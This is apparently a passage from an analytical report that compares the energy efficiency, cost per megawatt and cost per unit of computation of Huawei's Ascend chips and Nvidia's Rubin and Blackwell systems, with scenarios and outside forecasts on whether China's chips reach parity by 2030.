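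There are few measurements from real workloads on Ascend. Huawei reported about 30% utilisation when it trained its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 chips. At that utilisation, an Atlas 950 cabinet would do about 0.18 exaFLOP/s of useful FP8 work per megawatt. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. This suggests that very large training runs are possible on Chinese chips, but Meituan didn't disclose the utilisation or the time lost to failures.

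Cunningham makes the best case for Huawei's efficiency. He estimates that a GB300 generates 2.9 to 3.3 times as many tokens as an Ascend 950DT but uses about the same energy per token. This is possible in principle because generating answers depends heavily on memory bandwidth, where Huawei is less far behind. But he modeled the systems rather than measuring them, and his result seems to require a much lower power figure than Huawei's own.

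To match the GB300's energy per token, the 950DT would have to draw about a third as much power. The older GB200 draws about 1.9 kW per package at rack level, a third of which is roughly 0.6 kW. Huawei's cabinet uses 1.56 kW per chip, so the 950DT would use about 2.5 times as much energy per token as an Nvidia chip with the GB300's throughput and the GB200's power. Cunningham's estimate could still be right if Huawei's cabinets draw far less than 100 kW when they generate text.

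Even if the 950DT matched the GB300, it would trail Rubin by a factor of about two at low speeds per user and four at higher speeds. Huawei is further behind in training, where Cunningham estimates that a GB300 delivers eight to ten times the throughput of a 950DT. Using the same power figures, that would be about seven to eight times as much per megawatt.

### The gain Huawei would need each year

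No one has published the power of a Feynman rack, so the US level in 2028 is an estimate. TSMC's 4.2-fold gain over a decade is about 15% a year. Nvidia's 2028 systems would reach about 15 exaFLOP/s per megawatt at FP4 if they improved only at that rate, and about 22 if Nvidia repeated the doubling from the GB200 to Rubin.

| Level for Huawei to reach by late 2030 | Dense FP4 (exaFLOP/s per MW) | Total gain over the Atlas 950 | Gain needed each year |
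|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 2026 | 11.1 | 9.7 times | 1.8 times |
| US level in 2028, low | 15 | 13 times | 1.9 times |
| US level in 2028, middle | 22 | 19 times | 2.1 times |

The power draw of Huawei's cabinet is uncertain, but it has little effect on the required gain. If the cabinet drew 70 kW at full speed, Huawei would still need to improve its computation per megawatt 1.9-fold each year to reach the middle level. Nvidia took about two years to double its computation per megawatt, a gain of about 1.4-fold each year.

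Huawei has room to improve efficiency without EUV machines. TSMC's figures imply that moving from its 7 nm to its 2 nm process improved efficiency about 2.9-fold. Rubin uses an older process than 2 nm, so if SMIC's N+3 is about as efficient as TSMC's 7 nm, manufacturing accounts for a factor of less than 2.9 in Rubin's 9.7-fold lead. The remaining factor of at least 3.3 would come from differences such as circuit design, number formats and power use outside the chips.

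In a very favourable case, Huawei would eliminate that factor of at least 3.3. SMIC would also improve its process as quickly as TSMC, gaining 1.75-fold over four years, and folding would add the 1.33-fold gain estimated earlier. Together these would raise efficiency about 7.7-fold, to roughly 9 exaFLOP/s per megawatt. The result could be somewhat higher, because 3.3 is a minimum, but it would be close to Rubin's level in 2026. To reach it, Huawei would have to use folding to save power, so its chips would gain little speed from folding.

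Power also limits Huawei's plans for individual chips. At the Atlas 950's efficiency, the 28 petaFLOP/s planned for the Ascend 980 in 2029 would take about 25 kW per chip. Even if each chip could draw 5 kW, Huawei would need an efficiency of 5.6 exaFLOP/s per megawatt, which would require a 1.7-fold improvement every year from 2026 to 2029. If Huawei matched Nvidia's recent pace of doubling efficiency every two years, it would reach about 4.6 exaFLOP/s per megawatt in 2030, slightly below the GB200.

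## Cost per megawatt and cost per unit of computation

At 2026 prices, a data centre full of Huawei's newest chips costs about half as much per megawatt as one full of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so China already does better than the equal cost per megawatt that the forecast claims. However, FP4 computation costs about five times as much in the Huawei data centre.

### What a megawatt costs in the US

Servers are the largest part of the capital cost per megawatt. They contain the AI chips and their HBM, ordinary processors, additional memory, and storage. An operator also needs networking equipment, land and buildings, transformers and backup generators, and cooling equipment.

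The cost per megawatt depends on whether the estimate counts server power or total facility power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a typical large US site costs $44 million per megawatt of server power, including $30 million for computing hardware. The same site costs about $30 million per megawatt of total facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. A comparison that used server power for one country and facility power for the other could be wrong by almost half.

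The investment firm Bernstein estimated that data centers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein put each rack at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. The AI chips made up 39% of the total. Nvidia had given a figure of $50–60 billion per gigawatt, which Bernstein thought was for later generations of chips.

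Rubin sites cost more. The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, expects them to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That would cover $32 billion for 3,557 racks, at about $9.1 million each, and $15 billion for other equipment and construction. The racks would draw at most 227 kW each, or 807 MW together, so Foxconn's gigawatt must include cooling and other overheads. The cost is about $58 million per megawatt of computing equipment.

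| US site | Cost per megawatt of whole site | Cost per megawatt of computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Typical large site, late 2025 (Epoch AI) | About $30 million | $44 million |
| Blackwell (Bernstein) | $35 million | Not stated |
| Rubin (Foxconn) | $47 million | $58 million |

The price of a Rubin rack is uncertain. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate of $7.8 million, including about $50,000 for each Rubin chip, with memory making up a quarter of the total. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* attributes Bernstein's $9.1 million estimate to a forecast that HBM4 will triple in price to $53 per gigabyte in 2027. At that price, the HBM in one rack would cost $1.1 million. At $7.8 million per rack, Foxconn's site would cost about $42 billion per gigawatt.

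### The break-even rule

The cost of a unit of computation is the cost per megawatt divided by the computation per megawatt. If a Chinese site does a third as much computation per megawatt as a US site, for example, it can match the US cost per unit of computation only if it costs no more than a third as much per megawatt.

Inefficient chips make cost per megawatt look better. Suppose two systems have the same price and speed, but one draws twice as much power. The hardware for that system costs half as much per megawatt, but the buyer gets no more computation and pays more for electricity.

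Nvidia's products illustrate the rule. By the estimates above, a Rubin site costs 34% more per megawatt than a Blackwell site, but Rubin does about 2.1 times as much FP4 arithmetic per megawatt as the GB200, so each unit of computation costs about a third less. Ibarra and colleagues reached a similar result when they counted both capital and running costs. They put the total cost of owning a Rubin chip at $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for a GB200, but Rubin still generated about 1.5 times as much text per dollar at speeds of up to 100 tokens per second for each user.

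ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compared a Chinese site and a US site of 400 MW each. It assumed that a CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, costs about $8 million and draws 600 kW, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack costs $2.6 million and draws a quarter as much power. Construction costs $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the US. ChinaTalk set aside power at each site for cooling, ordinary processors and storage, which left 312 MW for AI systems.

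The totals and the last three rows of the table are calculated from ChinaTalk's inputs and the systems' peak BF16 speeds, which are 300 petaFLOP/s for the CloudMatrix and 180 petaFLOP/s for the Nvidia rack.

| | China, CloudMatrix 384 | US, GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | 520 | 2,154 |
| AI hardware | $4.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Construction | $2.4 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Total | $6.6 billion | $9.6 billion |
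| Capital cost per megawatt of site | $16.4 million | $24.0 million |
| Peak BF16 speed | 156 exaFLOP/s | 388 exaFLOP/s |
| Capital cost per exaFLOP/s | $42 million | $25 million |

Per megawatt, the Chinese site costs about two-thirds as much as the US site but provides 40% as much computation, so each unit of computation costs 1.7 times as much. Only about half of the $3 billion saving comes from cheaper construction, and the rest comes from buying fewer systems.

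ChinaTalk's estimates of training speed, about 130 exaFLOP/s for the Chinese site and 250 for the US one, give a smaller gap of 1.3 times. Those speeds are 83% of peak for Huawei and 64% for Nvidia. Huawei's software is less mature, so its systems seem unlikely to run closer to their peak than Nvidia's. ChinaTalk also leaves out the price of ordinary processors and storage, which helps explain why its US site is cheaper than Bernstein's.

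The commentator Zephyr makes a more favourable claim for China, that computation cost about the same there as in the US in 2025. In Zephyr's account, a gigawatt of data centre cost 2 to 2.3 times as much in the US, but US chips did 2.5 to 3 times as much computation per watt. Those figures imply that computation cost between 1.1 times (2.5 / 2.3) and 1.5 times (3 / 2) as much in China as in the US.

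Zephyr also estimates a larger cost advantage for China than ChinaTalk does. For the Chinese site to cost half as much as the US one, a CloudMatrix would have to sell for about $4.6 million instead of $8 million. Bernstein's $35 million for the US is 2.1 times ChinaTalk's $16.4 million for China, a ratio within Zephyr's range, but the two estimates cover different equipment.

### The price rises of 2026

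Huawei has matched Nvidia on performance per dollar before. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, calculated that the Ascend 910B of 2022 had about a third of the H100's 16-bit speed at about a third of its price ($16,000 against $44,000). By late 2025 Nvidia was ahead again. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, found that Nvidia's H200 gave 16% more processing per dollar than the Ascend 910C, and that the B300 did better still. Its figures imply that the B300 gave about 1.7 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 910C.

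At the prices Epoch AI assumed, the B300 delivers 0.34 teraFLOP/s of FP4 arithmetic per dollar and the Ascend 950DT delivers 0.10, but the two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar.

That tie depended on a price that is now out of date. Reuters reported on 10 September 2026 that Huawei had raised its indicated price for the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), 20–50% above its quotes two months earlier. Bloomberg's source put the rise at about 60% in three months and said the chip now cost as much as Nvidia's B200, according to *Huawei-Aktie*, an article on the German site finanzen.net. Actual prices vary with order size and extras such as networking.

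Huawei's other chips became more expensive too. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) reported in March that the 950PR would cost around 50,000 yuan, or 70,000 with faster memory. According to Reuters, its price rose from a starting price of 60,000 yuan at the beginning of the year to more than 80,000 by September. The older 910C went from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000. The chip designer Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20–30%.

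Nvidia's customers face smaller price increases. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026) reported that many servers with Nvidia chips will cost over 15% more from early 2027, also because of memory.

The next table converts the Chinese prices at the exchange rate in the Reuters report. These prices are for cards, which include some components besides the chip.

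| Chip | Price | Dense FP4 per dollar (teraFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth per dollar (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, September 2026 | $16,400 | Not supported | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950PR, September 2026 | $11,900 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Ascend 950DT, Epoch AI's assumption | $20,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT, September 2026 | $37,300 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Nvidia B300, Epoch AI's assumption | $40,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
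| Nvidia Rubin, Tom's Hardware's figure | $50,000 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

At the September price, the B300 gives 6.3 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT and almost twice as much bandwidth. If the B300's price also rose by 15%, it would still give 5.5 times as much arithmetic per dollar and 1.6 times as much bandwidth. The 950PR has slower memory than the 950DT but now gives more arithmetic and more bandwidth per dollar. However, a buyer who needs to serve each user quickly can't simply replace one fast chip with several slow ones.

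A megawatt powers 640 Ascend 950DTs in Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinets. At the September price, those cards cost $23.8 million. ChinaTalk's figure for construction adds about $6.7 million per megawatt of computing equipment, bringing the total to about $30.5 million. That total favours China in a comparison of whole sites, because it leaves out any switches, processors and storage that the card price doesn't cover.

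| Capital cost | Atlas 950 site | Rubin site | Atlas 950 relative to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per megawatt of computing equipment | $30.5 million | $58 million | 0.5 times |
| Per exaFLOP/s of dense FP4 | $27 million | $5.2 million | 5.1 times |
| Per exaFLOP/s of FP8 | $52 million | $10.5 million | 4.9 times |
| Per exaFLOP/s of BF16 | $98 million | $46 million | 2.1 times |
| Per petabyte per second of memory bandwidth | $11.9 million | $9.6 million | 1.2 times |

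To match Rubin's cost of FP4 computation, the Chinese site would have to cost about $6 million per megawatt ($58 million / 9.7). Construction alone costs more than that, so the site couldn't match Rubin even if Huawei gave its chips away.

The two sites are much closer in cost per unit of memory bandwidth. Their costs would be equal if the 950DT's price fell to about $28,000. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, the cost would be about 20% lower at the Chinese site.

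### Margins, subsidies and yield

Ford and King give Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, as 75%. If Chinese chips became cheap enough to compete with Nvidia's outside China, Nvidia could therefore halve its prices and still have a gross margin of 50%.

Nvidia's margin also matters when analysts compare Huawei's production costs with Nvidia's prices. Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's gross profit was about 29% of the cost of a Blackwell site. Without it, the site would cost about $25 billion per gigawatt instead of $35 billion. Comparing Huawei's costs with Nvidia's prices would therefore make China look about 1.4 times more competitive than comparing the two companies' costs. The profit is a real expense for a US company that buys Nvidia's chips, but for the US as a whole, most of it is a transfer from one company to another.

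Huawei doesn't publish its margin on Ascend chips. Its September prices may include a large profit, since Chinese buyers have few alternatives, and Huawei could later cut prices by accepting less profit. The state can also lower the price through subsidies. Blablová and Rahman describe low yields as a financial burden that requires state support, and IFP expects Beijing to cover part of the extra cost when Chinese labs use less cost-effective chips. Subsidies can bring the buyer's cost down to the US level, but China still has to pay for the extra wafers, memory and power.

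Yield determines how many of those wafers Huawei needs. At the 26% yield attributed to SMIC, a factory has to make 3.8 dies for every good one, compared with 1.1 at TSMC's 90%. Each good die therefore costs 3.5 times as much to make, assuming wafers cost the same. Raising SMIC's yield to 50% would roughly halve the cost of each good logic die. The price of a finished Ascend would fall by less, because memory and packaging make up much of its cost.

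### The supply and price of HBM

Chinese chipmakers have increasingly turned to the grey market for HBM since the US tightened controls in December 2024. Reuters' sources said chipmakers typically pay several times the price outside China. How much this adds to the cost of a 950DT is very uncertain. Epoch AI uses $15 per gigabyte for smuggled HBM, a figure it calls very conservative. At that price, the 950DT's 144 GB would cost about $2,200. Three times Bernstein's forecast price for HBM4 would be $159 per gigabyte, or about $23,000 per chip. Huawei uses older HBM, which should cost less, but if its cost came close to the second figure, memory could account for most of the chip's price.

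China's own supply of HBM is growing quickly from a very low base. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, will raise the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that the smaller company XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it for Huawei. It also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it.

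Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC can supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, and only for the 96 GB version. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from the two companies, a ratio that falls to 11 by 2028. TrendForce relays a report that CXMT has begun making HBM3E on a small scale and plans a large expansion in 2027. That would increase both the supply of memory and its speed, since each HBM3E stack moves more data.

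By 2030, CXMT could have ten times the HBM capacity it has at the end of 2026. In a more optimistic case, Epoch AI assumes 600,000 HBM wafers a month across all of China. Huawei could then make chips equivalent to 12–18 million H100s in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

More domestic HBM supply should remove much of the grey-market premium, but Chinese HBM may not become cheap, because CXMT's yields may be low and a worldwide shortage would let it charge more. Smuggling couldn't make up the shortfall in supply. Smuggling ten times Huawei's domestic supply in 2028 would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

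### Chip lifetime, utilisation and number format

Using a chip for longer spreads its price over more computation. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW US site with GB200 racks costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year, including running costs. That figure would rise to about $13 million if the computing equipment lasted only three years, as ChinaTalk assumes for its sites, and fall to about $7 million if it lasted seven.

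Chinese operators might keep their chips longer, because replacements are scarce and power is plentiful. If they used them for seven years and US operators replaced theirs after three, the annual cost of a megawatt in China would fall by almost half relative to the US. But US operators could also keep their chips for seven years. They replace chips early only if the new ones earn enough to justify it, so early replacement isn't purely a cost disadvantage.

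Low utilisation raises the cost of useful work. Huawei reported utilisation of about 30% when it trained Pangu Ultra MoE, its mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters. If Nvidia's systems reached 40% on similar work, Huawei's cost disadvantage would grow by a third, from 5.1 to 6.8 times at FP4. An idle site has an extremely high cost per unit of computation, even though its cost per megawatt is low. ChinaTalk says that many Chinese data centres stand idle because they lack advanced chips and demand for AI hasn't yet caught up.

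Huawei's disadvantage against Rubin depends on the number format. It is about five times at FP4 and FP8 but only 2.1 times at BF16. In December 2025, IFP preferred FP8 for comparing training costs because AI companies weren't yet training large models in a way that gained the full speed of 4-bit arithmetic. The choice between FP4 and FP8 hardly affects the comparison for 2026 chips, but it will matter more from the Ascend 960PR onwards, because Huawei plans to increase FP4 speed much more than FP8 speed.

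### Electricity and spare grid capacity

China's cheap electricity has little effect on the cost of AI computation. In Epoch AI's model, the site pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, runs at an average of 71% of its capacity and uses 14% extra power for cooling and other overheads. Electricity then costs $0.59 million per megawatt a year, or 7% of the site's annual cost. At the five cents that Fortune (2026) reports for western provinces such as Ningxia and Gansu, it would cost $0.35 million, which would reduce the annual cost by about 3%. In Beijing or Shanghai, where Fortune reports a price of 25 cents, the operator would pay more for electricity than in the US.

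Cheaper construction also helps a little. ChinaTalk says China saves $4 million per megawatt on construction, which is about $0.52 million a year if annualized as Epoch AI does, by multiplying building costs by 0.13. Together with western China's cheaper electricity, that would cut the annual cost of the US site by about 9%. A chip that does 40% as much computation per megawatt would need a 60% cut to match the US cost per unit of computation.

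Huawei's customers can pay more than Nvidia's for electricity per unit of computation, even where power is cheaper. Electricity costs 1.7 times as much at Epoch AI's US site as in Gansu, but an Atlas 950 cabinet uses 9.7 times as much electricity as Rubin for the same FP4 arithmetic. Electricity per unit of computation therefore costs almost six times as much with the Atlas 950 in Gansu as with Rubin at the US site.

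Spare grid capacity is worth more than cheap electricity because it saves time. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* that new transmission lines in advanced economies can take four to eight years and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. China plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW to spare by 2030, which Fortune says is three times what the world's data centres will need.

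In Epoch AI's model, if a finished US site had to wait a year for power, its idle equipment would cost about $7.9 million per megawatt, 13 times the site's normal annual electricity bill. A US operator can therefore afford to pay several times the usual price for power, for example from on-site generators, to avoid the delay. Foxconn estimates that electricity for a 1 GW Rubin site would cost $1.3 billion a year, or about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour at full load. Even at that price, a year's electricity costs less than 3% of what the site cost to build.

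### Scarce power and scarce chips

When power is scarce, cost per megawatt is the right measure for planning, because an operator with a fixed grid connection has to know how much capital it needs to use the full connection. Filling 100 MW with computing equipment would cost $5.8 billion for Rubin or about $3.1 billion for the Atlas 950. But Rubin would provide 1,110 exaFLOP/s of FP4 arithmetic, compared with only 114 for the Atlas 950. A high cost per megawatt can be a good sign for this operator, because it often means that each megawatt supports more valuable equipment.

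Cost per megawatt is a poor guide when chips are scarce, because the operator can't buy enough chips at any reasonable price to use the available power. The useful measures are then the number of chips available and the cost of the computation they provide. In China, chips are scarcer than power. If all 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 used as much power as those in an Atlas 950, they would need about 2.3 GW, or 0.6% of the spare power capacity Goldman Sachs expects China to have in 2030.

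The Chinese AI company DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, mainly to run its models, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. It may have to wait more than a year for the full order, because shortages of advanced memory and other components could limit Huawei's output of the chip to the low hundreds of thousands this year.

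At the September price, the cards would cost about $6 billion and draw about 250 MW. Rubin racks with the same total memory bandwidth would cost $4.2 billion and draw 105 MW, and racks with the same FP4 speed would cost $1.2 billion and draw 29 MW. DeepSeek can't legally buy Rubin, so it can sensibly pay Huawei's price as long as the computation is worth more than that.

In ChinaTalk's example of a Chinese site with Nvidia's H200, the hardware and construction would cost about $16.2 billion for 226 exaFLOP/s of training computation, or $72 million per exaFLOP/s. By the same method, the CloudMatrix site costs $50 million per exaFLOP/s and the US site $38 million. These capital costs don't support ChinaTalk's conclusion that the H200 would give China about as much computation per dollar as the US gets. But the H200 site would have 74% more computation than the CloudMatrix site on the same power,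 and Chinese companies could fill it with chips without waiting for Huawei to supply them.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios compare a Chinese site built in 2030 with a US site that uses chips from 2028, which are easier to match than those from 2030. All costs are in 2026 dollars per megawatt of computing equipment.

The US site costs $60 million per megawatt in all three, close to Foxconn's estimate for Rubin. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million* relays an estimate for the original Rubin Ultra rack, which has 144 chips and would draw about 600 kW. Adding Bernstein's higher memory price and the other costs of a Rubin site brings the total to about $58 million per megawatt.

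- **Memory stays scarce.** Huawei doubles its computation per megawatt every two years, as Nvidia recently has. HBM remains expensive, and a Chinese site costs a third more per megawatt than it does now.
- **Steady progress.** Huawei improves somewhat faster, and more domestic HBM keeps the cost per megawatt at about the 2026 level.
- **Everything goes well for China.** Huawei reaches the very favourable efficiency estimate of 9 exaFLOP/s per megawatt, while US efficiency improves only slowly. Cheap memory, better yields and subsidies make up for the cost of the extra silicon.

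LogicFolding improves computation per megawatt but also raises the cost per megawatt, because it uses more silicon. The folded chip in the earlier example, running at half its clock speed, needs 3.3 times as much logic silicon per megawatt (2 / 0.6).

| | Memory stays scarce | Steady progress | Everything goes well for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dense FP4 (exaFLOP/s per MW) | 22 | 22 | 15 |
| Chinese dense FP4 (exaFLOP/s per MW) | 4.6 | 6.5 | 9 |
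| US capital cost per MW | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Chinese capital cost per MW | $40 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Chinese cost per MW needed to break even | $12.5 million | $17.7 million | $36 million |
| US capital cost per exaFLOP/s | $2.7 million | $2.7 million | $4.0 million |
| Chinese capital cost per exaFLOP/s | $8.7 million | $4.6 million | $3.3 million |
| Chinese cost relative to US | 3.2 times | 1.7 times | 0.8 times |

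Steady progress is the most likely of the three scenarios. It would make Chinese FP4 computation about 1.7 times as expensive as computation at a US site with 2028 chips, down from five times today. If everything went well, Chinese computation could cost 0.8 times as much as US computation, but several unlikely things would have to happen together. Even then, it would cost 1.2 times as much if the US site delivered 22 exaFLOP/s per megawatt instead of the assumed 15.

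Including electricity changes each ratio by less than 2%, assuming capital costs are spread over five years and power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 8.34 cents in the US.

The number format and the choice of US chip matter much more. On Huawei's roadmap, its 2029 chip has 80% of Rubin's speed at FP4 but only 41% at FP8, so China's costs relative to the US could be about twice as high for 8-bit work. They would also double if the comparison used US chips of 2030 and Nvidia had doubled its computation per megawatt again at the same cost. Even in the scenario where everything goes well for China, its computation would then cost about 1.7 times as much as in the US.

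## When forecasters expect the gap to close

None of the main outside forecasters expects Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. They disagree about whether the gap is growing, largely because they measure it differently.

| Forecast | Date | Measure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blablová and Rahman: China stays at least one generation behind for the next few years | July 2025 | Mainly 16-bit speed and memory bandwidth | Past trends, plus a judgement about bottlenecks |
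| Council on Foreign Relations: Nvidia's lead per chip grows from 5 times to 17 times by late 2027 | December 2025 | Total processing performance | Both companies' 2025 roadmaps |
| Epoch AI: Huawei stays three to four years behind until at least 2030 | September 2026 | Mainly FP4 and FP8 speed | Roadmaps, checked against likely manufacturing, packaging and memory |

Huawei's roadmap gives no date for matching Nvidia chip for chip. The company says its networking can make up for weaker chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The Center for a New American Security's estimate, reported by Live Trading News, covers only the present. It puts the Ascend 950 at about half the performance of an H100, the same ratio as in Epoch AI's FP8 comparison.

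The Council's measure, total processing performance, comes from US export rules. It is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so doubling the speed by halving the precision doesn't raise the score. By this measure, the Ascend 950 is about a third weaker than the older 910C.

Epoch AI also forecasts a ratio of about 17 for 2027, but this doesn't confirm the Council's figure, because Epoch compares Rubin and the Ascend 950 at FP4. Both forecasts rely on Huawei's older schedule. Rubin has now shipped, so the FP4 ratio is already 17.5. If Huawei keeps to its new dates, the ratio will fall to about 9 when the 960DT arrives in early 2027 and to about 4 when the 960PR follows.

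The new schedule also shortens the lag in years, at least at FP4. Epoch AI expected the Ascend 970 to come close to Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200. The 960PR should reach the FP4 speed that Huawei had planned for the 970 in the third quarter of 2027, just under three years after the B200. But the 960PR's memory bandwidth is less than a third of the B200's. At FP8, the 960DT would only match the H100, at least four years after the H100 came out. Somala and Bye wrote their summary a week after Huawei announced the new schedule, and still thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030.

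### Ratios and years

Rubin's FP4 speed is about 17.5 times the Ascend 950's, a gap equal to four years of Nvidia's progress. The Ascend 950's FP4 speed is about equal to the H100's FP8 speed, which was Nvidia's best low-precision speed in 2022, and Rubin's FP4 speed is Nvidia's best in 2026.

The ratio therefore depends on how much the leader improved during the years of the lag. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

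| Year | Leader's speed | Speed of a follower four years behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | | |
| 2024 | 2 | | |
| 2026 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2028 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| 2030 | 54 | 6 | 9 |

From 2026 to 2028, the leader triples its speed while the follower only doubles its own, as the leader did from 2022 to 2024, so the ratio of the leader's speed to the follower's rises from 6 to 9. Both then triple their speed by 2030, so the ratio stays at 9. If the leader's speed instead stayed at 18 after 2028, the ratio would fall to 3 in 2030, although the follower would only have reached the leader's 2026 speed. Something similar could happen if Nvidia's Rubin Ultra turns out to be only slightly faster than Rubin.

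The trend also depends on the starting year. Blablová and Rahman found that the gap in 16-bit speed narrowed from about 10 times in 2018 to 3 times in 2025, but in their data the gap widened if the comparison starts in 2019. The last row of the table adds Nvidia's Rubin.

| Year | Leading Nvidia chip (teraFLOP/s) | Leading Huawei chip (teraFLOP/s) | Nvidia's speed relative to Huawei's |
|---|---|---|---|
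| 2019 | V100 (125) | Ascend 910A (256) | 0.5 times |
| 2020 | A100 (312) | Ascend 910A (256) | 1.2 times |
| 2022 | H100 (989) | Ascend 910B (376) | 2.6 times |
| 2024 | B200 (2,250) | Ascend 910C (752) | 3.0 times |
| 2026 | Rubin (4,000) | Ascend 910C (752) | 5.3 times |

In 2019, when TSMC made Huawei's chips, their specifications were better than Nvidia's. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, and Nvidia's lead has grown since. This suggests that manufacturing, more than chip design, has held Huawei back.

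Forecasts based on memory bandwidth are usually more favorable to China, but the most optimistic one has already failed. Blablová and Rahman calculated that bandwidth was growing by 24% a year in Chinese chips and 13% in others. They thought parity was possible as soon as the next generation, though they warned that export controls on HBM could hinder this. At those rates, Chinese chips would take almost ten years to reach parity, starting from 3.2 TB/s for the 910C and 8 TB/s for the B200. Nvidia's lead instead grew from 2.5 times to 4.8 times in the next generation, with 19.2 TB/s for Rubin and 4 TB/s for the Ascend 950DT.

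### The case for parity by 2030

The case for parity starts with Huawei speeding up while Nvidia is having trouble. Huawei has brought its next chip forward by three quarters and plans to raise FP4 speed 14-fold between 2026 and 2029, or about 2.4 times a year. Nvidia has reportedly halved the number of logic dies in Rubin Ultra, so its best chip may barely improve before Feynman. Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist said in August that Nvidia and other Western chipmakers were approaching insurmountable physical limits (Zhang, 2026, *Western chip giants could hit their limits*).

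If Feynman slips to 2029 or later and Huawei meets its targets, Huawei would overtake Rubin Ultra in memory bandwidth in 2029. An Ascend 990 that doubled its predecessor's speed would reach 56 petaFLOP/s at FP4 in 2030, well above the 38 that Epoch AI expects from Rubin Ultra.

Huawei's systems and software could also help close the gap. SemiAnalysis judged in 2025 that Huawei was a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in connecting them, according to AI Central's *The Engine of China's AI Leadership*. Inc. Russia reports that Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan thinks packaging, rack design and optical networks are reducing Huawei's disadvantage. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips and gave Huawei early access that it didn't give Nvidia or AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). If other Chinese developers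 also optimise their models for Ascend, Huawei's chips could run closer to their peak speed. A Chinese company that runs 4-bit models could then get as much performance from a Huawei chip in 2030 as a US company got from the best Nvidia chip of 2028.

This outcome is possible, but Huawei would have to meet several difficult targets in a row and Nvidia would have to be late. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, warns that Huawei has yet to back some of its numbers with a datasheet. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said of Huawei's 2031 density target, "We shouldn't believe it until we see it", according to The Daily Upside's *Huawei’s Chip Plans*.

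Even if all of this happened, Huawei would reach parity only in FP4 speed and memory bandwidth, and it would still need far more power for the same computation.

### Huang's argument about cheap energy

Jensen Huang argues that China doesn't need chips that match US ones. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that AI is a parallel computing problem, and asked, "Why can't they just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together because energy's free?" ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes the remark and disputes it. Huang has a commercial interest in the argument, because export controls look less useful if China can manage without Nvidia's best chips.

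He is largely right about energy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips of 2026 are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's output to 23 million. To match Nvidia with the same mix of chips, Huawei would need to make 26 times as many, or about 39 million. At the Atlas 950's 1.56 kW per chip, they would draw about 61 GW, which is only about 15% of the spare power capacity that Goldman Sachs expects China to have in 2030.

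Huawei can't make anywhere near 39 million chips. Eric Xu said in September that the company lacked the capacity to meet demand even in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. Measured by memory bandwidth, its share would be 3.2% in 2028. Huawei would also need more chips than Huang's "4x, 10x" implies, since one Rubin matches 17.5 Ascend 950s in FP4 speed.

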